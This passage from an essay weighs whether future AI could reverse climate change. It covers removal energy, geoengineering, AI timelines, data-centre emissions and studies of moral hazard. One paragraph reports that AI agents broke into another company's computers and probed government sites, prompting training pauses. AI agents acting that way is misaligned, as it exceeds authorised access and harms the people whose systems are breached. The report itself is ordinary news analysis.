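*E* = *RT* ln(1/*x*)

for each mole of gas, where *R* is the gas constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and *x* is the gas's share of the air. At room temperature that comes to about 120 kilowatt-hours per tonne of carbon dioxide. No machine can do better, whoever designs it. Existing machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air need something like 2,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne, mostly as heat. The world generates about 31,000 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, so the energy bill looks like this:

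| Warming to reverse | Carbon dioxide to remove | Energy with present machines | Energy at the physical minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 220 billion tonnes | 14 years of world electricity | 10 months |
| 0.5°C | 1,100 billion tonnes | 71 years | 4 years |
| 1°C | 2,200 billion tonnes | 142 years | 9 years |

Better engineering could therefore cut the energy needed by a factor of about sixteen at most. The remaining energy would have to come from a much larger supply, which a superintelligence with robots might be able to build. Removing 0.1°C of warming over fifty years with present machines would take more than a quarter of today's electricity output each year, which is a large but conceivable amount.

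However, removing carbon dioxide is a worse option than not emitting it. A coal plant emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide for every 1,000 kilowatt-hours it generates. Removing that tonne with present machines takes about twice as much energy as the plant delivered. Even at the physical minimum, removal would take about an eighth of the energy delivered.

Other ways of removing carbon dioxide avoid this energy demand. Trees use sunlight, but they need land and can burn down, which happens more often in a warmer world. Some crushed rocks absorb carbon dioxide naturally, but people would have to mine and grind hundreds of billions of tonnes. So far, hardly anyone does either deliberately at the necessary scale. Schleussner and colleagues put current removal by everything except forestry at about 2 million tonnes a year. Removing 220 billion tonnes over fifty years would require 2,200 times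 that rate.

Carbon180, a group that campaigns for carbon removal, suggests that today's removal capacity, mostly forestry, may be enough to return to 1.5°C if warming stays below 1.7°C. That seems optimistic about how long people would wait, because forestry removes roughly 2 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. At that rate, reversing 0.2°C would take more than two centuries even if all emissions stopped.

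Schleussner and colleagues want governments to prepare the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in case warming is worse than expected, but they don't think anyone can rely on having that capacity. An optimist about AI could agree that governments should prepare and doubt that the capacity is so uncertain. Somebody would still need to test the removal methods before AI could be used to expand them.

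### Dimming the sun

Aircraft could cool the planet much faster by spraying particles into the stratosphere that reflect a little sunlight back into space. Volcanoes already do this, and Mount Pinatubo's eruption in 1991 cooled the Earth by about half a degree for a year or so. This form of solar geoengineering would probably cost far less than cutting emissions or removing carbon dioxide.

The particles fall out within a couple of years, so people have to keep replacing them, while the carbon dioxide stays in the air and keeps acidifying the oceans. If people suddenly stopped, the warming that the particles had hidden would arrive within years instead of decades. Climate scientists call this termination shock. Ending a programme after two years would do little harm, but ending one after thirty years of rising emissions and neglected sea walls could be catastrophic.

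Its supporters often describe the method as a temporary measure until carbon removal catches up. Schleussner and colleagues warn that it could be needed for centuries, and the arithmetic supports them. If the method hid 1°C of warming, people would have to remove 2,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before they could stop using it. At 10 billion tonnes a year, that would take 220 years.

Solar geoengineering also weakens the case for waiting for AI in particular. Engineers could probably develop it without superintelligence. It is harder to get governments to agree on who sets the temperature and to keep the programme running through wars and changes of regime. Relying on a programme that must run without interruption would be especially dangerous if AI brought the upheaval that believers in the singularity expect. If an AI disaster grounded the aircraft, any survivors would also face a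 sudden climate disaster.

### When forecasters expect AI

Forecasts of general AI differ by decades, partly because forecasters mean different things by it. Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from volunteers, runs two main questions. The first is about "weakly general" AI, which must pass as human in a text conversation designed to expose machines, do well on tests of language and mathematics, and learn an old video game. The second is about a stronger version, which must pass as human through two hours of questioning by judges, answer expert questions and assemble a model car.

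The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it set a demanding threshold, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when machines could take over every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results.

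| Forecast | What has to arrive | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than top professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
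| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation | 2116 |

The last two rows are a reason to treat every row with caution. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two questions should have nearly the same answer, but the researchers' answers were 69 years apart. The survey is also three years old, and AI has advanced very quickly since then.

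The institute's dates are less optimistic than they look, because its median of 2050 assumes that such AI will exist before 2100. Its experts gave an 80% chance that most of their panel would agree that it does. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050. But the institute also thinks recent results show that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Metaculus forecasts also span a wide range. When the median for the stronger system was 2033, forecasters gave a one-in-four chance of a date after 2045.

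The research organisation METR measures the length of task an AI system can complete by how long the task takes a skilled person, and counts a system as capable of a given length if it succeeds half the time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its short timelines, estimates that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. In May 2026 METR put it at 16 hours or more for the best system it had tested, and said its current tests could not reliably measure anything longer. If that doubling time held, by mid-2027 AI would reach tasks that take a person a working month, and in the second half of 2028 tasks that take a working year. METR's tasks are mostly well-defined software tasks, and succeeding at half of them falls far short of being able to run a power grid.

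All of these dates are for the arrival of general AI, and repairing the climate would take longer. Suppose that general AI arrives in 2033 and takes ten years to bring net emissions to zero and build an industry that removes 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If the world keeps emitting 40 billion tonnes a year in the meantime, it would add 680 billion tonnes by 2043 and warm to about 1.7°C. Warming would then not return to 1.5°C until about 2089.

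If the same AI arrives in 2050 instead, warming reaches 2°C and the return takes until about 2174. A 17-year delay in the AI's arrival thus delays the return by 85 years. Each year of waiting postpones the return by five years, because the industry needs four more years to remove that year's emissions.

A very capable AI might remove 40 billion tonnes a year instead of 10. In the first case, this would bring the return forward from 2089 to about 2055, but with present machines it would use more than two and a half times the world's current electricity output. Halving emissions between now and 2043 would achieve the same date with only 10 billion tonnes of removal a year. So even someone who confidently expects AI in 2033 has good reason to cut emissions before then.

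### The pauses of 2026

AI developers may also decide to slow down. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 after its agents, AI systems that act on their own, broke into another company's computers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its rival Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI had stopped training its newest models until it had better safeguards.

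In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to coordinate on a slower pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

A pause of a few weeks would hardly affect the climate, but in the example above, a coordinated five-year slowdown would delay the return to 1.5°C by 25 years. That delay is a good reason not to make climate policy depend on the fastest forecasts, particularly when the people best placed to meet them are asking for more time. It is still a weak argument against slowing down, since a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't repair the climate for us.

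### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

In the example, AI takes ten years to transform the world's energy system. An intelligence explosion might do it faster, but the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that there will be one. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He denies that they would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were as far beyond humans in intelligence as humans are beyond mice.

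Thorstad first argues that claims of explosive growth in intelligence need very strong evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and then rises towards infinity. Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model that extended the growth of world population in the same way and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

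He gives four reasons to expect slower growth:

- **Good ideas get harder to find.** American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.
- **A single bottleneck can hold up everything else.** If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the last tenth, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.
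- **Physical limits intervene.** Chips overheat, factories cost billions, and transistors are approaching the size of atoms.
- **More computing power brings disappointing gains.** In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing produced only steady, linear improvement.

Thorstad also finds the best-known opposing arguments weak. The philosopher David Chalmers relied largely on a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person to defend the idea that smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines. Thorstad points out that one example from the beginning of computing can't show that the pattern continues through many rounds of self-improvement.

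The best reply concerns the hunt for ideas. Human researchers don't multiply when they make a discovery, but AI researchers might. Let *A* be the capability of AI and *R* the research effort that goes into improving it, and suppose that

growth rate of *A* = *R* / *A*^β

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as *A* rises, just as Thorstad says. But if AI does the research, so that *R* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate becomes *A*^(1−β). It then speeds up whenever β is less than 1.

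Thorstad's own example gives a rough value for β. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or about 21 times, while the research effort needed to maintain that pace grew eighteenfold, or about four doublings. That makes β about 4/21, or 0.2. Ideas did get harder to find, but far too slowly to stop this kind of feedback.

The weak point is the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to capability. If doubling the number of transistors adds only a little to a machine's ability as a researcher, the feedback fades, as Thorstad's evidence from chess and weather forecasting suggests. He challenged his opponents to produce a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and METR has since offered a candidate. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for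 GPT-5 (August 2025), though a later correction lowered some recent figures by up to 20%. But that progress relied on companies rapidly increasing their spending on chips and data, so it doesn't show that AI could keep it up alone.

The reply therefore works well against the claim about ideas but less well against bottlenecks. This matters because rescuing the climate requires an enormous amount of building, but not a machine a thousand times cleverer than us.

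### Which comes first?

Most forecasts have general AI arriving before the worst climate tipping points have had their full effect. The median Metaculus forecaster expects it in the early 2030s. Even the more speculative estimates for a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation begin in the late 2030s, Amazon dieback would take decades, and ice sheet loss would take centuries. Only the die-off of coral reefs is clearly set to come sooner than general AI. Someone who thinks AI is at least as dangerous as climate change therefore has a reasonable case for calling AI more urgent.

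But AI could worsen the climate problem before it helps solve it. If AI made the world richer, people would fly more, eat more meat and use more steel and cement, all of which produce emissions that are hard to cut even with cheap electricity. Reversing the extra 0.1 to 0.8°C of warming in Ye and colleagues' weak-policy scenarios would require removing 220 to about 1,760 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If that warming also pushed an ice sheet or the Amazon past its tipping point, even a more capable later AI might be unable to restore it.

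The order could also be different. AI might come late, governments might restrain it, or it might prove useful without being revolutionary. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right, there is about a one-in-five chance that general AI doesn't arrive this century. Climate shocks could also make AI harder to manage. European governments dealing with failed harvests and frozen gas lines would have less attention for negotiating an agreement on superintelligence.

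Planners adapting to a hotter world can mostly ignore the possibility that warming will later be reversed. Schleussner and colleagues found that even an almost complete reversal would begin to affect adaptation decisions only for plans that look at least 50 years ahead, and few do. A town building a flood barrier in 2030 has to design it for the highest water it will face before any reversal takes effect.

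## What has been observed: AI's energy use and the argument in politics

Forecasts disagree about when AI might help the climate, but AI is now used widely enough to check what it has done so far. Most of the evidence concerns data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises 32 member governments, updated its figures in April 2026. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the agency reports that data centres used 485 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, up 17% from 415 billion in 2024. Global electricity demand grew by only 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

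Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity. The IEA's *Artificial intelligence* projects that they will use around 950 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the total. AI accounts for only part of this, because data centres also store photographs, stream films and run bank accounts. But electricity use at sites built mainly for AI grew by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

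The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimated that generating this electricity emits about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5% of global emissions from burning fuel. The agency now expects about 350 million tonnes in 2035. It expects electricity use to double sooner, by 2030, so it must be assuming that the power gets cleaner. These figures exclude emissions from backup generators, making chips and constructing buildings. That is probably a large omission, because Google's supply chain produces about 80% of the company's emissions.

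### How companies power new sites

Technology companies buy more renewable power on long-term contracts than any other industry. They have also signed contracts with existing nuclear plants and with developers of small reactors that nobody has built yet. The IEA expects renewables and natural gas to supply most of the extra electricity.

Developers can build a data centre faster than a grid operator can connect it, so some American developers plan to burn gas on site. In a set of IEA slides, *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) counted 47 gigawatts of such projects, many of them only proposals. Satellite images suggest that work has started on about a fifth of them. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity may be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

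On-site gas isn't clearly quicker, either. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025 and manufacturers are struggling to keep up. Developers also have to install 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the site needs, because a data centre's demand swings sharply and the centre can't tolerate a power cut.

If 20 gigawatts of these gas plants ran at 60% of capacity, they would emit roughly 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 0.1% of world emissions. But a gas plant can run for thirty years, well past the date when many AI optimists expect it to be unnecessary.

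### Google and Microsoft

Google has good reasons to want clean power and plenty of money to pay for it. Its chief sustainability officer wrote in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) that the company signed contracts for a record 12 gigawatts of clean energy in 2025. Its electricity use rose 37% that year, yet emissions from its own operations fell 2%. But supply-chain emissions rose 25%, largely because it bought so much new hardware.

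Google's overall emissions grew by 18% in 2025 and were 81% higher than in 2019, ESG Dive reported. The company aims to halve its 2019 emissions by 2030, so it would have to cut them by about 72% in five years. It also wants to run on carbon-free electricity around the clock by 2030. It already buys as much renewable power over a year as it uses, but solar power bought at noon doesn't run a server at midnight. The carbon-free share of the electricity it uses has stayed at about 65%.

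Brandt admitted that these goals are "getting harder" to reach. She blamed long waits for grid connections, supply chain delays, fragmented markets and regulation. Google has some of the world's most capable AI, but the kinds of bottleneck that Clatterbuck and her co-author described are slowing it down.

Microsoft has promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030. Its emissions rose from 16.2 million tonnes to 20.3 million in its 2025 financial year, roughly 58% above the 2020 baseline, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft promised to be carbon negative. Its emissions just jumped 25%*. The removal contracts it added in 2025 should remove 45 million tonnes over three decades, or about 1.5 million a year.

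Part of the increase comes from a change in accounting. Companies can buy certificates from existing wind and solar farms and count their own electricity as clean, even though the purchase adds no new clean power. Microsoft paused this practice to spend the money on new supply, according to its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026). Its emissions from purchased electricity rose by about 2.3 million tonnes, from nearly 2% of its total emissions to 13%. That is more than half of the total increase, so the change in accounting may explain a good deal of it. The certificates also made earlier years look cleaner than they were.

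Neither Google nor Microsoft argues that AI makes climate goals pointless. Google wrote that the growth of AI must not become "a rationale for lowering our environmental standards" (quoted in Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring*, 2026). But competition can weaken a goal even when no one makes that argument. *Microsoft May Abandon Its Clean Energy Powered Data Centre Targets* (Marsh and Ford, May 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft was considering delaying or dropping its target of matching its electricity use with renewable purchases hour by hour. The company had not made a final decision, and a spokesperson said only that it was still looking for ways to keep the easier yearly target.

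### What AI applications might save

AI's supporters weigh these emissions against the fuel that AI helps other people save. Google estimates that nine of its products cut users' emissions by 41 million tonnes in 2025, about three times its own emissions as it counts them for its climate goals. The products include thermostats that learn a household's habits and a map service that suggests routes that use less fuel. People did use these products, but the saving depends on Google's estimate of what they would have emitted otherwise, which nobody can observe.

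The IEA made a much larger estimate, that AI could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, about four times what it expected data centres to emit. As it explains in *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, it took results from case studies of AI already in use and scaled them up to whole sectors. Better control of heating and cooling, for example, saves about 10% of a building's energy, and better routes and driving save 5 to 10% in transport. The IEA assumed that people would overcome most of the barriers to using these methods, though it allowed for regions that lack the digital equipment.

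The case studies describe observed results, but their spread across the world economy is an assumption. The IEA acknowledged that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure widespread adoption and that the effect in 2035 could be marginal. It also called the savings "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change", in a passage quoted in Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). Contributors to the full report, the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), included Google and Microsoft. Its reviewers included employees of OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, but also many independent academics, and its conclusions are hardly flattering to the industry.

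In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) reached a higher figure from only three sectors: electricity, meat and dairy, and cars. They estimated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, while data centres would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion.

Their method starts from the S-shaped curve that new technologies often follow, spreading slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. They scored each clean technology from −2 to 2 on how affordable, attractive and accessible it is, and used curves based on earlier technologies to turn the scores into market shares. Then they judged how AI would change the scores by 2035. For instance, if AI made plant-based or cultured meat tastier and as cheap as ordinary meat, the share of alternative proteins would reach 27 to 50%, instead of 8 to 14%.

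That one change accounts for up to 3 billion of the 5.4 billion tonnes. Up to half the market would have to switch to alternative proteins in about a decade, and shoppers have so far been slow to adopt them. Another 1.8 billion tonnes comes from raising the output of wind and solar farms by up to 20% through better forecasting and grid management. AI can only recover power that would otherwise be wasted, and most grids waste much less than a fifth of the wind and solar power they could use, so this looks optimistic too. The remaining 0.5 to 0.6 billion tonnes comes from shared cars and cheaper electric ones.

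Some of their choices instead make AI's climate benefit look smaller. They left out more than half of the world's emissions, and they assumed that data centres' electricity would be no cleaner in 2035 than in 2022. Their underlying data aren't public, so outsiders can't easily check how much each choice affects the result. Even the full saving would close only about 36% of the gap between the emissions path they expect these sectors to follow and an ambitious one.

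| Estimate | Yearly saving | What people have observed | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt, nine Google products in 2025 | 41 million tonnes | Use of the products | What users would have emitted without them |
| IEA, existing applications in 2035 | 1,400 million tonnes | Savings in individual case studies | Adoption across whole sectors |
| Stern and colleagues, three sectors in 2035 | 3,200 to 5,400 million tonnes | How earlier technologies spread | How far AI improves the cost and appeal of clean ones |

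### Why more output may use up the savings

When a machine uses less energy, running it costs less, so people often run it more. Economists call this a rebound effect. If AI cuts the fuel a car burns per kilometre by 10% and people then drive 11% further, the saving disappears. The IEA warns that driverless cars could have this effect by drawing passengers away from buses and trains. Google's estimate covers nine products, including Waymo, its driverless taxi service.

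AI's own electricity use shows how growth can outpace efficiency. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If people had used AI only for the same tasks as before, its electricity demand would have collapsed. Instead, more people used it, and they began generating video and running agents on long tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. Efficiency gains didn't cause all of this growth, but much of it would have been unaffordable without them.

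Stern and colleagues left out of their calculation rebound effects and any help AI gives to high-emission industries. Oil companies were among the first to use large computers, which helped them find and extract fuel, and they now use AI for the same purpose. If AI makes oil cheaper to produce, people will probably burn more.

AI may also increase energy use by making people richer. In its 2026 update, the IEA estimated that AI applications could save 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3% of the energy that the world's homes, vehicles and businesses consume. It also estimated that economic growth caused by AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4%. The two percentages have slightly different bases, but growth could cancel the whole saving, even before counting the electricity for data centres. The IEA expects much of this growth to come from office work in rich countries, which limits the effect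 because such work needs relatively little energy. In its analysis, energy policy and technology matter far more than growth from AI. Ye and colleagues found that AI adds substantially to emissions under weak climate policy. The IEA's estimates are far smaller, but they give little reason to expect AI to reduce emissions by itself.

### Schmidt's bet

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, made a well-known version of the hopeful argument in October 2024. At an American think tank's event, an interviewer asked him whether the world could meet both AI's energy needs and its climate goals. ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’* quotes him as saying that the goals were out of reach "because we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". He mentioned better batteries and power lines, but thought AI's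 needs would far outweigh any improvement they brought. He expected companies to save energy to lower their power bills, but dismissed the idea that conservation could be enough.

Schmidt was defending a policy of letting AI companies use as much energy as they need. The best argument for it starts with how little the companies emit. If strict limits on AI halved data-centre emissions in 2035, they would save about 175 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 0.5% of what the world now emits by burning fuel. Schmidt would win his bet if unrestricted AI cut everyone else's emissions by more than that. The IEA considers savings eight times as large possible.

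The IEA's figure also excludes any breakthroughs. New energy technologies have taken more than thirty years on average to get from invention to first sale, and another twenty to reach a mass market. AI might shorten the first stage considerably, because it is good at searching through enormous sets of candidate materials. For example, researchers have made fewer than one in ten thousand of the possible perovskites, crystals that could make solar panels cheaper. Data-centre owners are also paying for early versions of clean technologies, including advanced geothermal power and very large batteries, which may make them cheaper for everyone.

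This is a reasonable argument against capping AI, but it doesn't justify neglecting the rest of climate policy, because the stake is small only while others keep cutting emissions. If governments gave up on their climate goals and waited for AI, the emissions at stake would be the whole world's, roughly a hundred times what data centres are expected to emit in 2035.

Schmidt's answer also assumes, without saying so, that missing the climate goals would make further effort pointless. A world that misses 1.5°C can still stop at 2°C instead of 3°C, and every tenth of a degree it avoids is warming that nobody has to reverse later. His explanation for the failure makes the bet look worse too, because if people will miss the goals through bad organisation, they need better institutions more than new technology. A reader commenting on a critical post about Schmidt made much the same point, writing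 that people fail to tackle climate change even though they know what to do.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote that post, *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*. He pointed out that Schmidt has a large financial stake in companies that build AI, and asked readers to take the conflict of interest seriously. They should, especially since Schmidt offered an opinion about the odds and no calculation. But a conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, and doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

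Marcus also objected that AI was already harming the environment, while its benefits were still only promised. He thought chatbots used most of the energy but reasoned too poorly to help much with the climate, whereas specialised AI might help but received much less money. His low opinion of language models now looks mistaken, given their progress on METR's tests. But his distinction still fits the savings observed so far, most of which come from specialised tools that do jobs such as heating buildings and planning routes without superintelligence.

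Finally, Marcus argued that a few billionaires and their companies shouldn't make a bet of this size for everyone else. This objection would hold even if Schmidt had the odds right, because people in low-lying countries would bear much of the loss if the bet failed, and they have no say in how much energy an American company uses.

### Burgum and the race with China

At a conference in Washington in spring 2025, US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum criticised energy policy built on the idea that the greatest threat to the world is "a degree of temperature change in 2100". He said that losing an AI arms race to China was a more serious danger, according to the Washington Examiner's *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming*. Days earlier, his department had introduced emergency rules that cut the approval time for fossil fuel and mining projects, but not for wind and solar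 projects, to 28 days at most.

He went further in September at Gastech, a gas industry conference in Italy where he was promoting American gas. "What's going to save the planet is winning the AI arms race," he said (Schonhardt and Hiar, *Burgum*, E&E News, 2025). He said he worried about what warming would do to the next generation, "but that's all solvable". Around the same time, the government he served halted work on nearly finished offshore wind farms and cancelled a $4.9 billion loan guarantee for a grid upgrade.

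Burgum's argument is mainly that AI matters more than climate change, and it doesn't depend on a singularity. Even if AI only gave China better weapons and a stronger economy, he could still say that losing the race was worse than a degree of warming. Only the word "solvable" brings in the hopeful argument, and he didn't say who would solve the problem, how or by when. His "degree" fairly describes how much more the planet might warm by 2100 under the more optimistic projections, but that would be on top of the warming that has already happened.

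Burgum's ranking of the threats supports his policy only if restricting wind and solar power helps America win the AI race. His reason for thinking so was that wind and solar are intermittent, while data centres need electricity around the clock. That is a good reason to build some gas plants or batteries as well, but it doesn't seem to justify stopping work on a wind farm that is nearly ready to produce power.

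Jesse Jenkins, an energy modeller at Princeton University, told the reporters that blocking cheap clean power was the biggest threat to America's ability to shape the future of AI. Wind, solar and batteries made up more than 80% of the generating capacity the country added in 2024, while buyers of gas turbines faced waits of several years. China, the rival in Burgum's race, required new data centres in its national computing hubs to get 80% of their electricity from clean sources. Someone who cared only about winning the race would probably build every kind of power plant they could.

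### From present AI to future AI

We can't infer from these figures what a far more capable system could do. If AI invented a cheap way to capture carbon tomorrow, the emissions data wouldn't reflect it until somebody had built the plants. Google's rising emissions and the savings from its thermostats are therefore both poor evidence about whether a superintelligence could repair the climate. AI's share of emissions is small today, but it may not stay small if computing keeps growing as fast as some economists expect.

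Present experience is more useful for judging whether people would apply AI to the problem once they had it. Energy companies could already use it to reduce waste and lower costs. When the IEA asked them what kept them from using it more, they most often cited a shortage of staff with digital skills. A superintelligence might not need those staff, but somebody would still have to give it access to the power grid and let it make changes.

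## Experiments and surveys: whether hope of a technical fix reduces effort

Schmidt and Burgum used the hope of an AI rescue to defend policies they already wanted. The professor who thought of retiring from chicken breeding had nothing to gain from the idea, but it still affected him. Whether belief in a rescue makes people do less is a separate question from whether the rescue will come. Researchers have tested the effect of such beliefs for more than a decade, mostly with two other promised fixes, removing carbon dioxide from the air and reflecting sunlight back into space.

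Critics of both fixes worry that the hope of a fix will reduce effort, a problem known as moral hazard. The term comes from insurance, where a driver with full cover may park less carefully. Hope of a fix could also increase effort. People who hear that scientists are thinking of spraying acid into the stratosphere may decide that the climate is in worse trouble than they thought, just as a patient whose doctor mentions amputation may start taking diabetes seriously.

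### Carbon removal and solar geoengineering

The best-known evidence of moral hazard comes from Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR)*. They gave 984 American adults information about ways to remove carbon dioxide, then measured how threatening the participants found climate change and how much they supported policies to cut emissions. Reading about certain methods, or about carbon removal in general, made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly lowered support for the policies.

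The word "indirectly" matters here. The researchers assigned the reading at random, so they could tell that it caused the drop in perceived threat. But they didn't assign how threatened people felt, and people who feel less threatened may oppose climate policy for other reasons. Overall support also might not fall, because the same information could raise it in some other way. The team later ran two more experiments, in which some participants also read about heatwaves, floods and rising seas. The results were mixed, according to CLOSUP's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*, a summary from a University of Michigan policy centre.

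Learning about solar geoengineering has tended to increase support for cutting emissions. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, told some of their 650 or so German participants about spraying reflective particles, then measured how much participants would pay to offset carbon emissions. Those who had been told would pay more than those who hadn't, apparently because the method frightened them. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts*, found that Americans who learned about solar geoengineering were more likely to back a national carbon tax.

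Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* that both analyses adjusted for answers people gave after reading the information. If the information had changed those answers, adjusting for them could hide a real effect or create a false one.

Their own experiment avoided this. They randomly gave 2,509 Americans a message about cutting emissions, one about solar geoengineering, both, or neither, and averaged each person's support for eight climate policies. People who read both messages scored 0.053 standard deviations higher than people who read neither, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of support to about the 52nd. This difference could easily be due to chance. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.12, so a large fall in support is very unlikely.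 The estimates for geoengineering alone were also small and positive.

Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* (2024), ran a much larger test on Facebook, with about 340,000 people. Mentioning geoengineering in appeals for climate action made little difference unless the message or the messenger was extreme.

### How good the fix sounds

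Much of the disagreement between studies probably comes from how attractive each made the fix sound. Antoan and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Raimi and co-workers in which reading a very optimistic account of solar geoengineering, which suggested that "we wouldn't have to do much more", could lower Americans' support for cutting emissions. A more moderate description had no such effect.

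Antoan and colleagues also asked participants whether technology had a good chance of completely solving global warming within 50 years without large emission cuts. Learning about geoengineering made people less confident of this, so the experiment, though otherwise one of the best, doesn't test the effect of hoping for a rescue. Someone who accepts the hopeful argument about AI believes that the fix will be complete and cheap and will arrive whatever anyone does now. Raimi's optimistic message comes closest to this belief, and it's the one that reduced support.

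Political views matter too. Marlow and Makovi (2023), in *Non-transformative climate policy options decrease conservative support for renewable energy*, found that including carbon capture as a policy option lowered American conservatives' support for renewable energy. This result may have little to do with complacency, since people who dislike wind farms will welcome an alternative whether or not they think it will solve the problem.

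People may also overestimate how complacent others will become. In 2022, Andrews and colleagues ran games with real money, which Antoan and colleagues also describe. Players who had to set policy expected others to make less effort if geoengineering was available, but the experimenters found no sign that the others did. Sandberg's guess on the Extropians list that 95% of people would become passive may have been a similar overestimate.

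### Good news about science

Belief in the success of science in general is closer to belief in the singularity than belief in any particular climate technology is. In *Start making sense*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Rutjens (2012) describes four small experiments that he ran with Marijn Meijers. In three of them, students read one of two made-up news articles. One described rapid scientific progress against cancer, HIV and climate change, and mentioned electric cars and floating cities. The other said that progress was real but often too slow for urgent problems.

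In one experiment, 41 students rated their environmental attitudes and intentions on a seven-point scale. Those who had read the optimistic article averaged 5.15, against 5.95 for the others. They also chose fewer organic products on an imaginary shopping trip, an average of 1.95 out of six against 3.10, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In another experiment, 84 students imagined running a factory that had agreed to filter its smoke 60% of the time. Those who had read the optimistic article chose to run the filters 70% of the time and the others 83%, both above the agreed level. The difference disappeared among students who had first recalled an event they fully controlled.

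Rutjens attributes this to a need for order. If science seems to have the world under control, people have less need to feel in control themselves, and behaving sustainably is one way to get that feeling. He reports that students who read the optimistic article did find life less random.

These experiments are the best evidence that technological optimism reduces effort, but they are weak. The difference in attitudes among the 41 students is about one standard deviation, which is very large for the effect of a 420-word article. It is roughly twenty times the difference that Antoan and colleagues measured in thousands of people. In a separate group of 102 students, the articles changed belief in science's ability to solve climate problems by only 0.4 points out of seven. Very small studies often exaggerate effects, because only large differences reach statistical significance in them. The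 experiments also had no control group that read neither article, so the optimistic article may have had no effect while the sobering one made people try harder.

### Hope about AI itself

No published experiment seems to have raised people's hopes about AI and then measured their support for cutting emissions. The closest is *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), which randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI could save energy in buildings, to read that AI uses as much electricity as whole countries, or to read nothing. Half of each message group saw the text credited to a scientist and half saw it credited to the news, but the credited source made hardly any difference.

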